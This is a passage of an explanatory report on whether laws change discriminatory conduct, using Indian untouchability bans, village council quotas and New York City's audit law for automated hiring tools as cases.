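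Conduct changed more in places the Civil Rights Act covers, such as wells and shops, than in homes, where the Act does not oblige anyone to share a meal. This is some evidence that the law changed conduct, but it is not strong, because people would probably give up these customs in public before giving them up at home even without a law.

Thorat's 2015 data cannot extend the series on wells because they concern economic life and come from 425 Dalit households in one district. About 41% of farm labourers said upper-caste employers had denied them work because of their caste, and 86% of respondents said upper castes avoided selling them farmland or refused to. It is also an offence to refuse to deal with someone in the ordinary course of business because of untouchability, but an employer who picks another worker does not have to give a reason.

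### The fall in recorded violence

Serious crimes against Dalits may also have become less common. The political scientist Peter Mayer found that rates of murder, rape and arson against Dalits had fallen significantly since a peak in the early 1990s, according to The Hindu's *Checking crimes against Dalits* (2018). Murder counts have been high in recent years, but population growth can keep the count high while the rate falls, and Mayer's finding, published in 2017, does not cover later years.

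The timing of the decline fits the Atrocities Act, which came into force in January 1990. But Mayer found that crimes against Dalits followed the overall murder rate across states, and he attributes much of the decline to a general fall in violence, which he credits to a better economy and a more responsive state. A special law for Dalits would not explain why other people were also safer.

Murder is a poor test of the expressive effect. Everyone already knew before 1989 that murder was a crime, so they could not have learned from the Act that others disapproved of it, though some may have learned that the state cared about Dalit victims.

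### Other reasons the wells may have opened

Piped water is the strongest rival explanation for the change in Maharashtra. The Civil Rights Act applies equally to wells and temples, yet exclusion from water fell much further than exclusion from temples. Pipes would explain the difference, since a village can replace its well with taps but has no such substitute for its temple. Surveyors in 1970 already found less discrimination at taps than at wells. If officials put a separate tap in the Dalit quarter, exclusion from the old well might stop mattering even if nobody's views had changed.

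Taps alone did not guarantee Dalits access to water, however. In parts of Marathwada in 1991, upper castes told Dalits not to touch them, and when Dalits in the village of Patoda Budruk tried to take water from one, the village boycotted them. The gap between Dalits' access to water and to temples may also be smaller than it looks. Upper-caste villagers in 2000 claimed that Dalits stayed away from temples by choice because most had converted to Buddhism. The villagers had an interest in saying so, but it was probably true of some Dalits.

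Schooling could have made Dalits more aware of their rights and less dependent on farm work. Mayer found no significant link between Dalit literacy and lower crime rates, which counts a little against this idea, though he studied violence, not access to wells.

The effects of migration and work outside farming are harder to separate from those of the law. In the wage example, a job in town raised the council's award from 3,000 to 4,000 rupees because it made the threat of going to court more credible. But a labourer who can leave may get better treatment by threatening to leave, even without a court. If untouchability fell fastest in villages near cities, that would be consistent with both explanations.

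Differences among Dalit castes suggest that something besides the law mattered. In Marathwada in 1991, many Mahars had given up their traditional caste tasks, while the Mangs, another Dalit caste with the same legal protection, mostly had not. The Mahars were Ambedkar's own caste and had a long history of political organisation, which may have helped them refuse such work, though they may also have had more schooling or better jobs.

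The surveys show that conduct can change a great deal while convictions stay rare, but not that the ban caused the change.

### Marriage at the legal age

Laws on the minimum age of marriage allow a more direct test because surveys can record how old each woman was when she married. Collin and Talbot (2017), in *Do Age-of-Marriage Laws Work?*, used household surveys from more than 60 developing countries. They reasoned that if a law makes some families wait, many more women should marry at the legal age than a year before it. Marriages jumped in this way at 18 in the Maldives, but not in Côte d'Ivoire, which had the same limit.

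Collin and Talbot (2022), in *Are age-of-marriage laws enforced?*, extended the test to more than 100 countries and found a clear jump in few of them. Only 44% of the countries had any increase at the general legal age, even counting increases that could be due to chance. The figure was 83% at the lower age at which girls could marry with their parents' consent, but in a typical period only about 30% of countries had a statistically significant jump there. The measure did not improve over time, and it usually got worse after a country introduced a new law.

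This finding counts against the kind of effect that Lane and colleagues found. If the law made families think much worse of a marriage at 17 than of one at 18, we would expect more of them to wait until 18. The finding is weaker evidence against the magnet effect. A daughter who can threaten to go to the authorities might put off marriage until 20, and if many did so, custom would change without any jump at the legal age. Collin and Talbot also warn that the absence of a significant jump does not prove that a country fails to enforce its law.

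Child marriage declined in most of the countries in their data over about fifteen years, including many where the test found no sign that the law was binding. An old custom can therefore fade even when the ban on it is not used, so a decline in Maharashtra would not by itself show that the law there caused it.

### What would isolate the law's own effect

Ideally, researchers would compare similar villages with and without the ban. They cannot do so in India, because most provinces had their own laws by 1950 and the 1955 Act then covered almost the whole country at once. But they can choose at random who learns about a law.

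Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj (2025), in *Can the law affect attitudes and behavior*, did this in rural Bangladesh, where 59% of women in their early twenties had married before 18. A 2017 law raised the maximum punishment for an adult who marries a child from a month in prison to two years, but it also let courts permit an early marriage in a minor's "best interests". In 2018 the researchers showed families with adolescent daughters a short drama about a girl's early marriage, made in three nearly identical versions. One mentioned only the old law, one the harsher penalties, and one both the penalties and the exception.

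Ten months later, girls in families that had heard only about the harsher penalties were 7 percentage points more likely to have married than girls in families that had heard about the old law. The increase appeared only where the father or a family elder had also watched the film. People who heard about the penalties also became less likely to think that neighbours and elders would approve of a later marriage, which is the opposite of the expressive effect. The version that mentioned the exception had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect on marriages.

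Amirapu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the increase. Some parents probably hurried to marry off their daughters before the authorities implemented the new law, and some elders reacted against a law so far from their own views by insisting on tradition. If hurrying was the main cause, the increase should partly reverse as the girls grow older, but ten months was too short to find out. The experiment also measured the effect of hearing about a law that already applied to everyone. A law may work differently once everyone in a village knows about it and knows that the others know.

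Researchers could run a similar trial on untouchability by telling people in randomly chosen villages what the Atrocities Act provides. They would then watch who draws water at the well over several years instead of relying on what villagers say, because people who have just learned that exclusion is a crime may stop admitting to it. They would also ask people what they think their neighbours approve of, to detect an expressive effect. Testing the magnet effect would require a different treatment, such as free lawyers for Dalits in some villages. If village councils there began to offer Dalits better terms in disputes that never reached the police, the threat of going to court would be the likely reason.

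The 2015 amendment offered another opportunity to test this view, because it named some forms of exclusion as atrocities and left others out. Repeated surveys of the same villages could have shown whether the named practices declined faster. But Parliament may have named the practices that Dalits were already challenging most strongly, and those might have declined faster anyway.

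## The view that bans hold when the people they protect have power

In August 1935, Dalit families in Kavitha, a village in Ahmedabad district, enrolled four children in the local school because the Bombay government had ordered public schools to admit them. Nobody stopped them, but the next day the higher castes withdrew their children. A few days later a Brahmin assaulted a Dalit, and the Dalit men went to the town of Dholka to file a criminal complaint. While they were away, villagers armed with sticks, spears and swords attacked their families and broke the roofs of houses belonging to the people they blamed for the enrolments.

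In *Untouchability and Lawlessness*, Ambedkar reproduces a report of what came next. The higher castes refused to hire Dalits, sell them food or let them graze their cattle, and for days they poured kerosene into the Dalits' well. In October the Dalits filed a complaint against some of the attackers. Vallabhbhai Patel, a close ally of Gandhi, made the Dalits withdraw it in return for a promise, which they could not enforce, that the attacks would stop.

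The Dalits of Kavitha had a government order on their side and were willing to go to court. They lost because they depended on the people they were accusing for work, food and grazing land. The fourth explanation, generalised from cases like this, is that a ban holds when the people it protects can withstand the consequences of pressing it, and otherwise fails, however well Parliament has drafted it.

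### A right that costs the complainant a job

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Enforcement starts with a complaint.
2. A complaint exposes the complainant to retaliation.
3. Someone who depends on the violator for work, land or water will usually find the retaliation worse than the violation.
4. Independence must therefore come with the right, or before it.

Ambedkar defended the second premise at length in *Untouchables or The Children of India's Ghetto*, which is available online from Round Table India. He pointed out that much of the retaliation was legal. A landowner could refuse to employ a Dalit, refuse to sell him anything, evict him or keep his cattle off a field, and the landowner's motive made no legal difference. Violence was a crime, but the police could record the complaint falsely and a magistrate could disbelieve the witnesses. Ambedkar thought this partiality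 was worse than corruption, because either side can bribe a corrupt officer. He also quoted the English historian R. H. Tawney, who wrote that the rights to vote and to join a union are worth much less if voting leads to eviction and joining a union leads to dismissal.

Imposing a boycott is now an offence, but the police closed Choti Lal Meghwal's case against the Rajput council. A landowner who simply hires someone else next season is even harder to prosecute.

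Some invented figures show how much dependence can matter. With the chances of registration, charge and conviction in the earlier example, about 9% of complaints end in a conviction. Suppose a labourer values a conviction at 100,000 rupees but would lose 60,000 rupees' worth of work by complaining. A complaint is worth about 9,000 rupees to him, so he stays quiet. He would still stay quiet if the state doubled the chance of conviction, and would complain only if that chance rose above 60%. A labourer who could find other work, and so would lose only 5,000 rupees, would complain even at 9%.

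Under both Indian statutes anyone may report an offence, which weakens the first premise. In Sarkolia, where the village head fined two Dalits for entering the temple, the Dalit Panthers brought in the police. An organisation can therefore supply the independence that a victim lacks. This makes the conclusion less demanding, because the law can help Dalits without land if somebody who doesn't fear the landowner will act for them.

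Outside help has to last, though. In 1924 a canal official visited the village of Rahian and ordered some Meghs, a Dalit community, to draw water from a well. They refused at first, probably because they knew what would follow, but he forced them. According to a newspaper report that Ambedkar reprints, villagers beat one of them unconscious the next day and closed all the wells and ponds to all the Meghs.

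### What Dalits thought would help, and who owns the land

The National Law School of India University asked 16 Dalit leaders whether things would be different if the Scheduled Castes were politically organised or economically empowered. Fourteen said yes. This is weak evidence, since the question was leading and people who organise for a living are unlikely to say that organising makes no difference.

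Dalit households seemed to disagree with the leaders. When the researchers asked what would end untouchability, 369 answers were strict law or awareness, and only 81 were education or economic strength. But households that thought untouchability had already declined most often cited education and improvement among Dalits as the reason, with 207 answers, compared with 87 for fear of the law. A poor family may well believe that education weakened untouchability and still want a strict law, because the family has little else to protect it now.

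The answers are also weak evidence because they vary so neatly by state. All 110 households in Andhra Pradesh named strict law or awareness, and all 106 answers crediting Indira Gandhi's rule for the decline came from Karnataka. Interviewers in different states probably recorded answers differently.

Land ownership allows a better test of economic power. In *Touch thee not*, Dasgupta and Pal (2021) used the 2011–12 national household survey and measured each community's power by its share of land, weighted by population. Upper-caste and Other Backward Classes households were less likely to practise untouchability where the Scheduled Castes had more power by this measure. The fourth explanation predicts this, but the finding is only an association. Dalits may have found it easier to acquire land where their neighbours were already less hostile.

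### Reserved seats and open streets

Village politics provides evidence closer to an experiment. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved village council seats and headships for the Scheduled Castes in proportion to their share of the population. The reserved headships move to different villages at each election, normally every five years, so researchers can compare villages that currently must have a Dalit head with villages that need not. The head has influence because councils maintain local roads and waterworks and help decide which households receive welfare.

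*When electoral quotas reduce caste-based discrimination* (Girard, 2018) uses a survey that recorded whether caste kept households out of some village streets in 1996 and 2006. The share of Scheduled Caste households reporting such exclusion fell by 20 percentage points over the decade, to 44.5%. These figures come from the Hindi belt, a populous region of northern India, according to the earlier abstract of *Don't Touch My Road* (Girard, 2016).

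While a village had a seat reserved for the Scheduled Castes, the share of households reporting exclusion from streets was about 10 percentage points lower, a drop of about a fifth from roughly half. The effect disappeared when the reservation ended.

Quotas can explain only a small part of the 20-point decline over the decade. The Scheduled Castes make up about a sixth of the population in the larger states, so roughly one headship in six is reserved for them at any time. A 10-point drop in a sixth of villages lowers the overall rate by less than 2 points. The effect may be a little larger because reserved villages tend to have more Dalits.

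Girard uses the timing to work out what changed in the reserved villages. A better opinion of Dalits among the higher castes doesn't fit the evidence, because the streets did not stay open after the head left office and Dalits did not report fairer treatment from employers. Higher aspirations among Dalits don't fit either, because in experiments aspirations respond at once, but the quota had a significant effect only after the end of its second year.

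Two explanations remain. The head may have enforced or negotiated access while in office, or the higher castes may have come to believe that shutting people out in public was no longer acceptable. The two-year delay slightly favours the first, since a new head needs time to build alliances, but villagers know the head's caste from election day.

Chauchard (2014), in *Can Descriptive Representation Change Beliefs about a Stigmatized Group?*, surveyed members of the dominant castes about their beliefs and intentions. They completed the survey themselves on an MP3 player, which should have made them more candid than they would be with an interviewer. Girard interprets this work as showing that a Dalit village head can change what people consider appropriate in public even if their private prejudice stays the same. Chauchard also found that people in reserved villages were less inclined to intimidate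 Dalits, but saw no significant change in private cooperation.

Both studies support the main claim of the fourth explanation, because conduct improved when Dalits held office even though the criminal law stayed the same. But the improvement in the streets lasted only while a Dalit held office. Five years with a Dalit head apparently did not leave Dalits with enough land, money or organisation to keep the streets open on their own.

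Neither study shows what the ban contributed. Excluding Dalits from a public street was illegal in every village surveyed, so a Dalit head could always threaten to call the police. These data don't show whether Dalit heads would have opened the streets just as effectively without that threat.

### More murders after the quotas began

Girard's later study, *Stabbed in the back?* (2020), is much less encouraging. It uses police records from 17 large states between 1992 and 2013. States held their first council elections with reserved seats in different years, so Girard could compare murders of Scheduled Caste people before and after the quotas began. The police count a murder in this category only if the killer belongs to neither the Scheduled Castes nor the Scheduled Tribes. These murders rose by 23% to 32% once quotas began, or about 200 more deaths a year.

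Better reporting probably doesn't explain the rise in recorded caste murders, because police can't ignore a murder as easily as an insult. If they had earlier recorded caste murders as suicides or ordinary murders and then begun to classify them correctly, the counts in those other categories should have fallen, but they didn't.

The increase began in the first year, before Dalit heads could have done much with their office, so some killers were probably trying to stop Dalits from using their new power rather than reacting to how they had used it. After a Dalit won the council presidency in Melavalavu, a village in Tamil Nadu, members of a higher caste murdered him and five other Dalits in June 1997.

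The estimate is uncertain. When Girard allows each state its own trend over time, the effect falls to the lower end of the range and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). An earlier study by the economist Lakshmi Iyer and colleagues found no such effect in a smaller group of 11 states. The 1993 amendment also strengthened the councils, so people may have fought harder over the seats partly because the seats were worth more. Still, the result holds when Girard drops any single state. It is also compatible with Mayer's finding that the murder rate fell after the early 1990s, since quotas could have slowed a decline that had other causes.

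A 2011 household survey adds some support. In villages where the headship was reserved for the Scheduled Castes, higher-caste households were about 10 percentage points more likely to report caste conflict than those in other villages, and 4 points more likely to admit practising untouchability. The second result is only marginally significant, and a single survey cannot show what those villages were like before the reservation.

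### When the income gap narrows

Economic gains might also provoke violence. Sharma (2013), in *Hate Crimes in India*, compared household spending with recorded crimes against the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in 415 districts between 2001 and 2010. The two groups spent on average 68% as much as the upper castes. Where their spending rose 1% relative to upper-caste spending, recorded crimes rose about 0.3%.

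When Sharma entered each group's spending separately, the link came from the upper castes, whose crimes against the Scheduled Castes and Tribes increased when upper-caste spending fell. Theoppressed groups' own spending had no significant effect, so the results don't support the conclusion that helping Dalits to catch up will get them attacked. The crimes that increased were mainly robbery, arson and other property offences. There was no such response for murder, rape, assault or offences under the two special statutes.

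Sharma interprets the pattern as a reaction to a threatened position in the hierarchy. Need could also explain why people steal more in bad times, but not why general crime showed no link to spending. The attackers seem to have singled out Dalit and tribal victims, perhaps because they expected the police to do little. If so, a programme that gave Dalits land or jobs would not necessarily increase crime, although one that made the upper castes poorer might.

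The effect is also small. If the spending ratio rose by a tenth, from 68% to 75%, recorded crimes would rise by about 3%. The figures depend on what victims report and police register, which is a bigger problem for robbery than for murder.

### Quotas for tribes and for tribal women

Brulé and Tóth (2022), in *Do Quotas In Two Dimensions Improve Social Equality?*, asked whether it matters who within a disadvantaged group gets the reserved post. Their main cases are village headships reserved for the Scheduled Tribes, which almost always go to men unless the state also reserves them for women. They used the same survey as Girard's work on streets. Respondents also reported how easy they found it to deal with other castes in public.

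In villages without a quota, 72% found it easy. Where the head had to come from a Scheduled Tribe, the share was about 20 percentage points lower, and conflict between castes was 16 to 19 points more likely. Where the head had to be a tribal woman, most of the damage disappeared. The study's combined estimates put those villages only about 5 points below villages with no quota. A separate survey in four states found a similar pattern in people's willingness to marry outside their caste.

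Brulé and Tóth argue that caste and male authority support each other, because families keep castes apart largely by controlling whom women meet and marry. A woman from a low-ranking group therefore has reason to challenge both. Their interviews in Chhattisgarh also suggest a more practical explanation. People from the Other Backward Classes resented welfare schemes that tribal heads brought to the village, which they themselves could not join. Tribal women, meanwhile, often settled disputes, and in one village they led a campaign to ban alcohol, which many residents credited for the lack of quarrels.

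The study has less evidence on Dalits. Quotas for Scheduled Caste men also seemed to make contact harder, or at least no easier, but the data contain only one case of a combined quota for Scheduled Caste women. Brulé and Tóth treat that part of the analysis as suggestive.

### How far the findings conflict

Having a Dalit village head seems to let Dalits use more streets, yet quotas seem to increase murders and make castes less comfortable with each other. Some of this conflict arises because the studies surveyed different people. In the street study, Dalits said whether they could walk somewhere. Brulé and Tóth asked everyone whether dealings with other castes were easy and respectful. A landowner who can no longer turn Dalits away from his street may well find relations less respectful, so both answers could be true of the same village.

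The studies also differ in what they compare, since the street study looks at villages within the quota system, while the murder study looks at whole states before and after the system began. A reserved seat could improve daily life for most Dalits in one village even as the prospect of such seats made a few men across the state more dangerous. The murder data cannot show whether the extra killings happened in the reserved villages.

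Girard suggests that quotas affect public and private conduct differently. Villagers openly and collectively enforce the rule about who may use a street, so it can change quickly when they change their minds about what others will accept. But an employer decides alone whom to hire, and a murderer tries not to be seen. This fits Chauchard's results and the finding that Dalits in reserved villages saw no improvement in the job market.

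This explanation fits the 2011 survey less well. Chauchard found weaker intentions to intimidate Dalits in reserved villages, while the survey found more conflict and more untouchability. Untouchability inside the home could grow while public hostility declined, but that would not explain more open conflict between castes. The survey result rests on the weaker of the two comparisons, which is a reason to trust that result less.

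### Backlash and the case for protection

Defenders of the fourth explanation can reply that such violence shows that power is changing hands. Kavitha was quiet until four children went to school. A village where Dalits never approach the well may record no caste crime, so a low crime rate is not evidence that a ban is working. CSH's *Untouchability in Rural India*, a summary of a book on the subject, reports that upper castes respond to any Dalit self-assertion with violence, even though the more blatant forms of untouchability seem to have declined. On this view, governments should protect the people who face backlash rather than withdraw the power that provoked it.

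The reply that violence can be a sign of progress needs a limit, because otherwise its defenders could count both peace and murder as evidence for their view. They should at least predict that violence declines where Dalits have better protection and fades as the new arrangement becomes normal.

The evidence that the state can protect people from a backlash is weak. Girard found no difference in the rise in murders between states with exclusive special courts and states without them. The test was crude, since a state counted as having such courts if a single district had one, but it does not support the idea that courts alone can contain a backlash. Girard's estimates also imply that the number of murders would start to fall only about 18 years after the quotas began.

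The Dalits' own political strength seems to have helped more. The rise in murders was smaller in states where the Bahujan Samaj Party, which has historically supported the lower castes, won more votes. Girard also cites work by Aneja and Ritadhi suggesting that murders may fall when parties representing the lower castes win seats in ordinary elections. In the 2011 survey, Dalit heads who won unreserved seats were not associated with more untouchability or more conflict. But only 7% of the heads in unreserved posts were Dalits, and voters probably elected them in places that were already less hostile.

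These results favour the fourth explanation, but they make it harder to act on. A legislature can reserve a seat by passing a law, but a party, a union or a base of landowning families takes decades to build. The people a ban restrains can organise too, as upper-caste groups did when they held strikes and went to court against the Atrocities Act. A right to sue, which some people now use in disputes over AI and biometrics, is quicker to create. Tawney's objection still applies, because the right is worth little to someone who cannot pay for the case or would lose a job by bringing it.

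## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and the employers who decide whether it applies

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias in the past year and the employer has published the results. No government had required such audits of commercial software before. The law gave rejected applicants no new right to sue. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency that mostly deals with matters such as licences, debt collectors and workers' pay, began enforcing it in July 2023. The agency received two complaints in the next two years, according to Hoodline (2026).

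### Audits, notices and fines

The law covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A program that ranks résumés can qualify, but a spreadsheet or junk mail filter can't.

The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, of different races and ethnicities, and of each combination of the two. For each group,

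impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of sorting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In an example from the city's rules, a résumé screener passes 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

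Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure, send out the required notices and keep using the tool without breaking this law. It might break other laws, and DCWP (2023) told employers to consult those when deciding how to respond to a bad result. DCWP enforces the audit requirement, but in a briefing for auditors it directed claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

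Employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use such a tool, and which characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days in advance. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study that sent Cornell University students to look for the audits, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days. The maximum may be higher, because a missing notice is a separate violation and the law does not make clear whether the city would count violations per tool, per job posting or per applicant. People can still sue under older discrimination laws, but not over a missing audit.

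### A test that only the employer can apply

The law's reach depends on what "substantially assist or replace" means. Under the agency's 2023 rule, a tool meets the test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

These are facts about how an employer makes decisions, and the software does not reveal them. For example, the law covers an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%, but not one that uses the same tool and gives the interview 40% and the score 35%. Few recruiters write down weights like these, and no outsider could check them. The agency advised employers to keep records of how they used each tool but did not require it.

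The test is even harder to apply when a tool makes the first cut. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 30 résumés the tool ranks highest, the interview may well count for more than the score among those 30, but only the score counted for the other 470. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer who thought such an employer arguably falls under the law. Another lawyer said that in many cases recruiters won't read the lowest-ranked applications, although employers often insist they don't trust the scores blindly.

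The rule's wording had an effect before enforcement began. Paul White, an auditor, told Fleischer-Black that several clients shelved their audits after reading the final rule, arguing that their staff were involved enough in the decisions.

### What 155 students could and couldn't find

The Cornell study drew 391 employers at random from a longer list, mostly firms that had recently hired the university's graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for audits and notices on the employers' websites and on two job sites, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

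Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Even this information was hard to find, because employers put it in page footers, in FAQs or among unrelated legal notices.

The study gives seven reasons why students might have found nothing for about 95% of these employers, and only some of them involve breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it chose not to publish or posted somewhere obscure. It may also send its notices by email, which the students could not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that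 comply but cannot tell whether the others are violating the law.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. These replies don't show how many employers were reading the law's definition too narrowly, because the group was small and self-selected, and some of the 23 surely used no hiring algorithm.

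The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and the law was only a few months old at the time. The result is too dated to show current compliance, but the definition that led to it is still in force.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

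State auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls were misrouted and never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Like India's few registered civil rights cases, the two complaints in two years are therefore weak evidence of how many violations took place.

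The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found a problem at one. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results. These violations were only suspected, and several may belong to one company, but the difference between the two reviews is still large.

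All 32 companies the city reviewed came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. An employer that posted nothing could expect not to be checked, so a review of this kind makes it safer not to publish an audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. Because the agency doesn't look for violations itself, its lack of evidence is weak support for the claim that they are rare. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another, promising better handling of complaints, technical advice from the city's technology office, and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a way to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the cases the auditors had found.

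*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The statute supports the staff's reading, since it lets the city's lawyers start a case without a complaint. But it requires no one to register a tool or answer questions about one, so the agency would have to start with very little information.

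The agency's leaders had never seemed keen on the task. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga promised an "education-first approach".

### A more aggressive agency in 2026

Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city agency around the start of 2026. In March he reported more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). In his May testimony he announced an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the agency's history, and listed many lawsuits and settlements. Neither testimony mentions the hiring law.

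DCWP's page for the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, had hardly changed either. In August 2026 it still said, in the future tense, that enforcement would begin on July 5, 2023, and it listed no amended rule, inspection or fine. The council did pass City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), but it only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. When the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed AI employment rules in August, the New York development it highlighted was the Comptroller's audit, which was then eight months old.

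Levine's agency could still issue a fine under Local Law 144. His plan for AI stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November WilmerHale, the law firm that published *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the agency publicises its victories, so its silence on Local Law 144 suggests that it had not yet won a case under the law.

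### Edelman's theory and the published audits

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, and set out a theory of symbolic compliance in a 1992 article and the 2016 book *Working Law*. In her theory, when a law forbids discrimination but is vague about how to comply, employers create visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure, which may or may not change whom they hire and promote. Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants spread these structures from firm to firm as the proper way to comply. Judges and regulators eventually accept them as evidence of fair treatment, so the employers the law was meant to restrain help decide what it means.

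The first part of this account fits New York well. The phrase "substantially assist or replace" was vague, and companies commented vigorously while the agency was defining it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) records that one participant asked for more examples of what the definition would exclude. Lawyers then helped clients conclude that the law did not apply to them. Some companies argued that they had to "publish" an audit only to their own candidates.

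If employers had reacted as Edelman describes, most would have bought a cheap audit and displayed it, but very few did. This is probably because an equal opportunity office reveals nothing awkward about the employer, whereas an impact ratio of 0.6 may attract a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* suggests that a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the city's fine instead of publishing such a figure.

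Fleischer-Black compared the five audits that the *Cybersecurity Law Report* could find in September 2023.

| Employer | Applications assessed | Lowest impact ratio | Groups left out as too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 | None |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 | 5 |
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, pooled from several employers | 0.82 | None |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 | 13 |
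| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 | 5 |

The low figures come from the two audits that had problems with small groups, in which a few people can change a ratio substantially. Similarly, the Cornell researchers found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they collected were below 0.8.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Few of the published ratios are low, which suggests that employers mostly post good results. But the auditors were describing whole tools, and the published figures are for individual ratios. A tool fails if the ratio for any one group is below 0.8, and the average report contained about 30 ratios, so the nine low ones could in principle be spread across most of the 13 distinct reports.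 Stronger evidence of selective posting comes from one employer that posted an audit with two low ratios and took it down before the students began their search.

The market for these audits is small, and the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Four firms prepared the five audits in the table. The consultancy DCI prepared two, for The Hartford and Frito-Lay, and left the tool's name out of both, as the law permits. Timko and Schmidt work at DCI, and their advice to prepare for stronger enforcement is good for its business. Edelman would expect professionals in this position to make the law sound both threatening and easy to satisfy with their services.

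Yet some auditors criticised the method they had to use. The Hartford's report warned that ratios from such small samples "may be volatile or meaningless". The auditors for Morgan Stanley and NBC Universal wrote that, in their professional view, a proper assessment would have examined something other than what the law requires.

A good ratio may also hide discrimination. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. One way this could happen is if an audit pools results from different jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The tool passes 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, and 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the second. The ratio for the less favoured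 group is 0.67 in each job, but the pooled ratio is a perfect 1.0.

The final step in Edelman's theory is only partly visible. DCWP found almost nothing wrong with audits in which the Comptroller's staff saw many possible faults, so it seems to have accepted the form of compliance without examining the content closely. It is unknown whether judges will treat a posted audit as evidence of fairness.

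### Employers who gave up the tools

Some employers apparently stopped using automated screening when the law arrived. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, heard from people who had stopped using AI tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. By then, about 25 companies had posted audits, and the city had brought no enforcement action. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply with the law.

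These reports suggest that the law isn't purely symbolic, because giving up a tool is a real change in conduct. But the evidence is thin, consisting of one employer's reply and a lawyer's account of conversations. A lawyer in Fleischer-Black's article had seen companies discuss leaving New York out but didn't know whether any had done so. Outsiders also can't distinguish an employer that gave up its tool in 2023 from one that still uses it and ignores the law.

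It is also unclear whether applicants gained. Schulman's clients worried that without software they would find fewer candidates from outside their usual networks, since firms in fields such as private equity have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth. That argument suits employers who want fewer rules, but the law doesn't produce the data needed to test it, because it doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of human recruiters.

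### What the four explanations predict

The punishment view fits most of the record. On Becker's reasoning, an employer with a covered tool publishes an audit only if

chance of a fine × fine > cost of the audit + expected legal cost of publishing

Suppose the fine for a year would be $500,000, the audit costs $20,000, and publishing a bad ratio would bring $50,000 in expected legal costs. An employer with a bad ratio publishes only if the chance of a fine is above 14%. An employer with a good ratio faces no legal cost, so it publishes if the chance is above 4%. This predicts few audits, most of them favourable, which is roughly what the students found.

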